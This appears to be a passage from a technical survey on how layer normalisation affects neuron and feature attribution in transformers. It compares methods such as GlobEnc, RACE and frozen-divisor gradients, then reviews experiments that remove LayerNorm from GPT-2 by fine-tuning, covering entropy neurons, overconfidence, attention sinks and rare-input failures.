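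Anthropic's work also compared its features with neurons, but Arora and colleagues note that it selected those neurons by activation size instead of tracing their effects. If a weakly active neuron matters because the normalisation layer divides by a small number, this selection would exclude it before anyone computed its credit.

### Scores based on length

Some methods ignore the output and measure how much a component adds to a vector. Kobayashi and colleagues introduced such a norm-based analysis of attention in 2020, and in 2021 they added the residual connection and the layer normalisation that follows it. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022) extended it in *GlobEnc* to the second normalisation in each layer of BERT and combined the results across layers. If $v$ is one token's contribution to the vector entering a LayerNorm, the decomposition computes

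$$\frac{v - \mathrm{mean}(v)}{s}\odot g$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the whole vector and $g$ is the gain. The score is the length of the result.

This method holds the divisor $s$ fixed and scores each contribution by its length, not by its component along a chosen direction. In the example, with RMSNorm and gains of 1, $a$ scores 0.849 and $b$ scores 1.131, even though the next layer doesn't read $b$. The scores also don't sum to the length of the full normalised vector, since they total 1.98 and its length is 1.41. Because the method divides by each token's own $s$, it recovers weak features that normalisation enlarges, but it gives no separate credit for changing $s$.

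Modarressi and colleagues tested their scores by comparing them with gradient-times-input scores for the same tokens. They used BERT models fine-tuned for sentiment, inference and hate-speech classification, and reported the average rank correlation:

| What the decomposition includes | Sentiment | Inference | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and residual connection | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
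| The same, with the first normalisation | -0.21 | -0.06 | 0.08 |
| The same, with both normalisations | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Adding one normalisation ruined the agreement, and adding the other as well raised it above its original level. This may be because one set of gains enlarges outlier coordinates and the other shrinks them again, so including only one is worse than including neither. The table is weak evidence about faithfulness, because the reference scores measure sensitivity rather than contribution, and Ali and colleagues had found them less reliable than scores with a frozen divisor. GlobEnc also omits the MLP's own contribution, so the MLP affects the scores only through $s$. To score neurons, an analyst would have to apply the formula to each neuron's activation times its output vector.

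*RACE*, by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), scores neurons using only a forward pass. It takes the update that an MLP or attention layer adds to the residual stream and measures how far each neuron's contribution extends in the update's direction, $\hat d$. A neuron with activation $a_j$ and output vector $w_j$ scores $a_j\,w_j^{\top}\hat d$, and the scores in a module add up to the length of its update. RACE then averages each neuron's score over many tokens from a domain, such as programming, and lowers it if the evidence is scarce or inconsistent.

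If $a$ and $b$ are the contributions of two neurons in one module, RACE gives them scores of 1.8 and 3.2, which add up to 5. The formula doesn't include normalisation, so if both contributions become a hundred times smaller, the scores do too, even though the normalised output stays the same. RACE can therefore miss a feature that is faint before normalisation, especially because tokens with large raw updates have the most influence on the average.

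RACE captures part of a neuron's effect on the divisor. Its score is exactly the rate at which the module's update gets longer as the neuron's contribution grows. In a model that normalises each module's output, such as OLMo 3, this rate is proportional to the neuron's effect on that output's divisor. In a pre-LN model, the next divisor depends on the whole stream. If the update points against the rest of the stream, a longer update can make the stream shorter, and the score then has the wrong sign as a measure of the neuron's effect on the divisor.

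To test the scores, Wang and colleagues set the five highest-scoring MLP neurons in each layer of Qwen3-4B to zero and measured accuracy on several benchmarks. They chose neurons using MBPP+, a set of Python problems, and used HumanEval+ as a second programming test:

| Neurons chosen by | MBPP+ | HumanEval+ | MATH-500 | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | 82.3% | 83.5% | 94.4% | |
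| Gradient-times-activation | 10.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.04 |
| AttnLRP | 74.9% | 83.5% | 95.0% | 1.15 |
| Average activation | 81.8% | 3.7% | 93.4% | 2.22 |
| RACE | 74.3% | 0.0% | 92.8% | 2.91 |

The specificity score compares the relative loss on programming with the loss on other subjects. RACE scored best for MLP neurons, while AttnLRP scored better than RACE for attention (2.00 against 1.62). But specificity doesn't measure faithfulness, and the neurons that gradient-times-activation selected were clearly important, since removing them ruined performance on everything the researchers tested. The result for RACE is hard to interpret, because accuracy fell to zero on one set of Python problems but by only 8 points on the other. Removing the neurons may have disrupted the format of the answers more than the ability to program.

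### Reading activations after normalisation

The simplest remedy is to record activations after normalisation. If a neuron adds $a_j w_j$ to the stream and the next module's normalisation has divisor $r$ and gain $g$, the neuron contributes $a_j(g \odot w_j)/r$ to that module's input. An analyst can rank tokens by this contribution, or by its projection onto a direction the module reads, instead of by $a_j$.

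The gain matters here, as it does for cosine similarity. Suppose the second coordinate in the example has a gain of 0.006, like the outlier dimensions that Qiu and colleagues measured. After division alone, $b$ contributes 1.131 and looks larger than $a$, but multiplying by the gain reduces its contribution to 0.007.

Little direct experimental evidence supports including the gain. The GlobEnc formula includes it, but Modarressi and colleagues added or removed whole normalisation layers, so their results can't separate the effect of the gain from that of the division. For a single linear map applied to the normalised vector, though, algebra is enough to justify including the gain.

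Each later module that reads a neuron's output scales it differently, because each has its own divisor and gain. A neuron in layer 5 of a 32-layer model might contribute strongly to the input of layer 6 but only faintly to that of layer 30, where the residual stream has a much larger norm. A backward pass with frozen divisors applies all of these scales and weights each path by its effect on the output. Reading activations after normalisation is therefore best for studying what one module receives, while frozen-divisor credits are better for explaining a prediction.

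### Recovering the effect on the divisor

| Method | Recovers a weak feature that normalisation enlarges | Recovers an effect on the divisor |
|---|---|---|
| Norm-based decomposition, GlobEnc | yes | no |
| Relevance rule of Ali and colleagues, RelP | yes | no |
| AttnLRP, if the divisor is constant | yes | no |
| Anthropic's attribution graphs | yes | no |
| Activations read after normalisation, with the gain | yes | no |
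| RACE | no | in part |
| Gradient-times-input | yes | yes, for small changes |
| Ablation with a free divisor | yes | yes |

An analyst can combine two of these methods with just two backward passes. One uses ordinary derivatives, and the other differs only in freezing the final divisor. The difference between a neuron's two credits estimates its effect through that divisor, and it equals the negative of the output times the neuron's share of the stream's length. Ranking neurons by the size of this difference would put entropy neurons at the top.

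In the three-token example, the entropy neuron added a vector of length 3 at right angles to a stream of length 4, which lowered the top logit from 5 to 4. With a frozen divisor, the neuron's credit for that logit is 0. It supplies 36% of the final stream's length (9/25), so gradient-times-input gives it -1.44, while the true effect is -1. This estimate has the right sign but is too large, because the neuron's vector is too long for a derivative to accurately predict the effect of removing it. Ablation can then check the few neurons that stand out.

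The same check would be useful for 12 neurons that Arora and colleagues removed from their circuits by hand. These neurons, each in a different layer, appeared for every dataset and at many token positions, and seemed to carry no information about the task. They may resemble the nearly always active neurons that Katz and Belinkov found in GPT-2 Medium. Because the method froze the divisors, their credits must have come from what they added to the stream. But the credits were for a sum of logits, which rises even when a neuron adds the same amount to every logit and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Crediting the neurons for a logit difference instead would remove this effect. Comparing derivatives taken with frozen divisors to ordinary derivatives would show whether the neurons also help to set the scale for everything else.

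## GPT-2 with its layer normalisation removed

Freezing a divisor simplifies the analysis without changing the model. Since 2024, researchers have also fine-tuned GPT-2 to work with a constant in place of every divisor. The resulting models predict text almost as well as before, but this does not establish that normalisation hides little of importance, because fine-tuning changed the models' internals and the largest model breaks down completely on a few unusual texts.

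### Replacing the divisors one at a time

Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, worked on GPT-2 Small and replaced each LayerNorm with

$$g \odot \frac{x - \mu(x)}{\bar s} + b$$

where $\bar s$ is a constant. What remains is linear, so the neighbouring weights can absorb it. Unlike a frozen divisor, which keeps each token's measured value, this constant is the same for every token, so the predictions change.

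The plan looked feasible because GPT-2's divisors vary little between ordinary tokens, though they are much larger on the first token of a text and on the end-of-text token that separates documents. But replacing all the divisors at once damaged the model beyond repair. Its loss stayed far above 20 or became undefined, whereas guessing evenly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a loss of 10.8.

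Heimersheim successfully removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 Small by disabling it gradually. The model has 25 LayerNorms, two in each of its 12 blocks and one before the unembedding. Heimersheim replaced their divisors with constants in turn, training for a few steps after each change so that the weights could adapt. The LayerNorm before attention feeds the queries and keys, which determine where a head attends, and the values, which hold what it copies. The values were more sensitive to a constant divisor, so Heimersheim kept their normalisation for longer. Until near the end of training, the first token had its own larger constant, as did end-of-text tokens on the value path.

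In the best run, the MLP layers lost their normalisation first, one layer every 20 steps, starting at step 200. The queries and keys lost theirs next, then the values, and the final LayerNorm was removed at step 1,040. A run of 1,000 steps used about 500 million tokens and took around two hours on one GPU.

After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, the model without LayerNorm had a loss of 3.014 on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. A copy fine-tuned for as long with its LayerNorms intact reached 2.989. The best run reached 3.000, against 2.966 for its own control. The controls are needed because fine-tuning alone lowers the loss from the original model's 3.095. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of sentence completion, was 29.5%, against 30.0% with LayerNorm, but guessing gives 25%, so accuracy had little room to fall. On another dataset, the Pile, the best run's loss was 0.05 worse,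 a difference Heimersheim estimated is equivalent to shrinking the model from 117 million parameters to 93 million.

### From GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 XL

Baroni, Khara, Heimersheim and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2 in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. An early version of their procedure worked on the small model but failed on larger ones.

The divisors drift during fine-tuning, so a constant measured in advance may no longer fit by the time a normalisation layer is removed. Baroni and colleagues therefore recomputed the average divisor on every batch and fixed it only when they removed that layer. For the two largest models, they used a running average over batches because single batches were too noisy.

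They also added a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\sigma - \hat\sigma)^2\big]$$

Here $\sigma$ is a token's standard deviation at the final LayerNorm, and $\hat\sigma$ is the batch average, excluding first and end-of-text tokens. The penalty trains the model to give all tokens similar divisors, so that a constant fits them better. This also reduces the variation in divisors that can hide features.

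GPT-2 Small went through 37 removals between steps 20 and 104, and GPT-2 XL went through 145 between steps 50 and 722. Removing the MLP normalisations caused the largest jumps in loss, but runs collapsed most often during the removal of normalisation from the attention values. The published XL model has 12 times as many parameters as the small one, but needed 800 steps in total compared with 300.

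Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, removed the layers all together instead. Their layers output a weighted average of the normalised vector and a fixed rescaling, and a single setting moves the weight from the first to the second over the course of training. The losses on OpenWebText are similar:

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | Removed layer by layer | Tapered together |
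|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.069 |
| Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.772 |
| Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.623 |
| XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.531 |

Removing LayerNorm layer by layer raised the loss by between 0.014 and 0.067 compared with the fine-tuned control, and by 0.025 for GPT-2 XL. Training for longer didn't close the gap, so LayerNorm seems to provide a small benefit that the other weights can't fully replace.

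### Direct logit attribution and attribution patching

Baroni and colleagues used the new models to check how well direct logit attribution predicts the effect of deleting an attention head's output from the final residual stream. If $r$ is the stream and $c$ the head's output, deleting $c$ changes the logits by

$$W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(r) - W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(r - c)$$

with the divisor recomputed in the second term. (They call this the direct effect, a name that Stolfo and colleagues give to the version with a frozen divisor.) They measured both quantities for the correct token's logit, for every head in GPT-2 Small, on 1,000 passages of 512 tokens. The error is the average gap between the two, as a percentage of the average size of the deletion effect:

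| Version of GPT-2 Small | Error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49% | 30–66% |
| Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | 58% | 39–75% |
| LayerNorm removed | 0% | 0–0% |

The zero follows from the algebra, since the two formulas are the same when the divisor is constant. The 49% is the more important result because it shows that the divisor accounts for a large part of the effect of deleting a head from ordinary GPT-2. It doesn't show that direct logit attribution is half wrong about where a logit came from, because the divisor is held fixed when answering that question. In the self-repair example, a head contributed 0.5 to a logit of 15, but deleting it lowered the logit by only 0.21, so the error there would be 138%. The error would probably be smaller for the difference between two logits.

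Attribution patching multiplies the change in an activation between two prompts by a derivative. Arora and colleagues use the same formula for their neuron credits, but attribution patching uses ordinary derivatives throughout. Researchers had blamed LayerNorm for much of the error in these estimates, because its derivative is zero along the vector being normalised. The team tested this on 480 prompts about who received an object, swapping the residual stream before each layer of GPT-2 Small. Removing LayerNorm did not detectably reduce the error, which rose by an average of 0.026 across layers, with a standard deviation of 0.082. The team concluded that the network's other nonlinear parts are the main source of the error.

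RelP, by contrast, made much better estimates for MLP outputs after freezing the divisors. But RelP also freezes attention weights and activation functions, and freezing the divisors may help little unless those are frozen too. RelP's test also swapped MLP outputs, while the other test replaced the whole residual stream at a position. That is a large change, and a single derivative would predict its effect poorly in most nonlinear networks.

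The final logits do become much easier to reason about. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, removed all 25 LayerNorms from a GPT-2-sized model with different attention and activation functions, at a cost of 0.0087 in loss. If the chosen token $y$ leads a rival $t$ by $m$ logits, and $u_y$ and $u_t$ are their rows of the unembedding, then changing every coordinate of the final stream by less than

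$$\frac{m}{\lVert u_y - u_t\rVert_1}$$

cannot put the rival ahead (the denominator adds up the absolute differences between the two rows). With a normalisation layer in between, there is no such simple bound. In a tiny model with a piecewise-linear substitute for LayerNorm, Somani's checking software could not settle the question for half of the 128 inputs in each task. It settled all of them in a version without normalisation.

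### Entropy neurons, confidence and the first token

Entropy neurons work by enlarging the final LayerNorm's divisor, so they should do nothing once that divisor is constant. Baroni and colleagues confirmed this in GPT-2 Medium by replacing the activations of the top three entropy neurons with their averages. In the original model, this cut the entropy of the predictions by more than 3% and changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the model without LayerNorm, neither the entropy nor the loss changed. The effect was also weaker in the fine-tuned control that kept its LayerNorms than in the original model, so fine-tuning accounts for part of the decline.

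The neurons' weights still looked the same, and the search picked out the same neurons in all three versions. Someone who looked only at the weights would therefore report that the entropy neurons work in a model where they no longer do. This is a reason to confirm such neurons by ablation in a model with normalisation.

The models also became overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. Losing the entropy neurons can't be the whole explanation, because disabling the top three in the GPT-2 Small control lowered its entropy to that of the model without LayerNorm, but the losses still differed by 0.06. In GPT-2 XL, the overconfidence nearly disappeared. Its entropy without LayerNorm (2.381) was between those of the original (2.396) and the control (2.358), and the gap between confidence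 and accuracy rose only from 0.022 to 0.025.

A possible cause, according to Kanavalau and colleagues, is that without a final normalisation, training can lower the loss by making the residual stream longer. A longer stream produces larger logits, which lower the loss whenever the correct token already has the largest logit. A final normalisation prevents this by fixing the length of the vector that reaches the unembedding. In small models that the team trained on children's stories, logits grew rapidly unless a penalty held the stream near a fixed size.

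The penalty in the GPT-2 experiments didn't limit the overall size of the residual stream, because its target was the current batch average. If every token's stream grows by the same factor, the average grows with it, and a model with uniform divisors incurs no penalty. It is still unclear whether this explains GPT-2's overconfidence, since the loss on tokens that the model gets wrong pushes the logits back down. The slides for *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, the 2026 conference version, list the cause as an open question.

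The first token's vector changed most visibly. In GPT-2 Medium, it normally grows to a length of about 3,600, while the vectors of other tokens stay around 500. Dividing by a constant suited to ordinary tokens would have left it about seven times too large when it reached the next layer. After removal, its length stayed between 300 and 500 throughout the network, even in runs without the penalty. Yet the share of heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention fell only from 55% to 45%. Most attention sinks therefore survived without the large vector that usually accompanies them, at least in a model that had time to adapt.

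### Does this mean that normalisation hides nothing important?

Heimersheim took the small loss penalty as evidence that treating LayerNorm as linear "probably does not obscure important model behaviour". The 2025 preprint concluded that LayerNorm cannot play a substantial role in language modelling. The conference version, *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, says only that LayerNorm isn't essential for comparable performance in these models.

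The experiments support only the narrower claim, that a nearby set of weights can do without varying divisors. They don't show that the original weights made no use of them. Unmodified GPT-2 fails when every divisor is constant, and its entropy neurons do affect its confidence. Fine-tuning could easily have moved a hidden feature somewhere more visible. The feature in the earlier example has a strength of 0.5 on a token whose divisor is 0.25, so it reaches the next layer at 2. With a constant divisor of 1, the earlier layers would have to write the feature at four times its old strength to have the same effect. A model that learned to do this would show no rise in loss, even if an analyst had missed the feature in the original model.

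A small average loss can also hide serious failures. Without LayerNorm, GPT-2 XL had an average loss of 130 on the Pile, a more varied dataset than OpenWebText, compared with 2.4 for the original model. Three of 10,000 sequences caused the increase, while the median loss rose only from 1.01 to 1.09. The failures began where a line break was followed by a form feed, a tab or another line break, in combinations missing from the fine-tuning data. Losses on single tokens then reached as high as 5 million. A final LayerNorm would have prevented such large losses, because it limits the length of the vector that reaches the unembedding and therefore the size of the logits.

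Baroni and colleagues ran most of their other tests on a version of the Pile that excluded sequences with tokens missing from OpenWebText. This filter makes the comparison on familiar text fairer, but it also removes the inputs most likely to reveal the failures that LayerNorm was preventing. Removing LayerNorm need not cause such failures, though. The XL model that Kanavalau and colleagues produced by tapering every layer had a loss of 2.65 on the Pile, and keeping the final LayerNorm lowered this to 2.53.

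GPT-2 is also an easy case. It dates from 2019, its largest version has 1.5 billion parameters, and its divisors were already fairly uniform. Kanavalau and colleagues caution that they haven't tested the extreme outliers found in large modern models. GPT-2 normalises only the inputs to its layers, so removing those normalisations doesn't test the effect of the extra LayerNorm in the SoLU models, which acted directly on the neurons, or of the output normalisations in Gemma 3 and OLMo 2.

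No one seems to have published a full removal of layer normalisation from a larger language model. The 2026 slides still list as an open question whether the method extends beyond GPT-2 XL and Pythia. In *DaMN*, Ryabykin, Zhelavskaya and colleagues (2026) delete normalisation layers from image models such as ViT-B and Swin-B, but their concern is speed and energy use.

Training without normalisation is a separate problem from removing it, because removal starts from weights learned with normalisation. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed Dynamic Tanh as a replacement in *Transformers without Normalization*. It is present from the start of training and remains nonlinear afterwards. Kanavalau and colleagues trained small models with normalisation at first, then gradually removed it from every layer but the last. The final loss was 0.7–1.5% higher than with normalisation throughout, but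 the largest model had only 30 million parameters.

There also seems to be no study comparing a model's features before and after removal, although this would be a fairly direct test for hidden features. Once the divisors are constant, a feature that relied on small divisors must either grow in the raw residual stream or reach the next layer more weakly. An experimenter could find features in the normalised activations of ordinary GPT-2, select those that are strongest on tokens with small divisors, and check whether their raw strength on the same tokens rises after removal, and by more than in the fine-tuned control. Heimersheim's models would be the better starting point because their training had no penalty pushing the divisors together.
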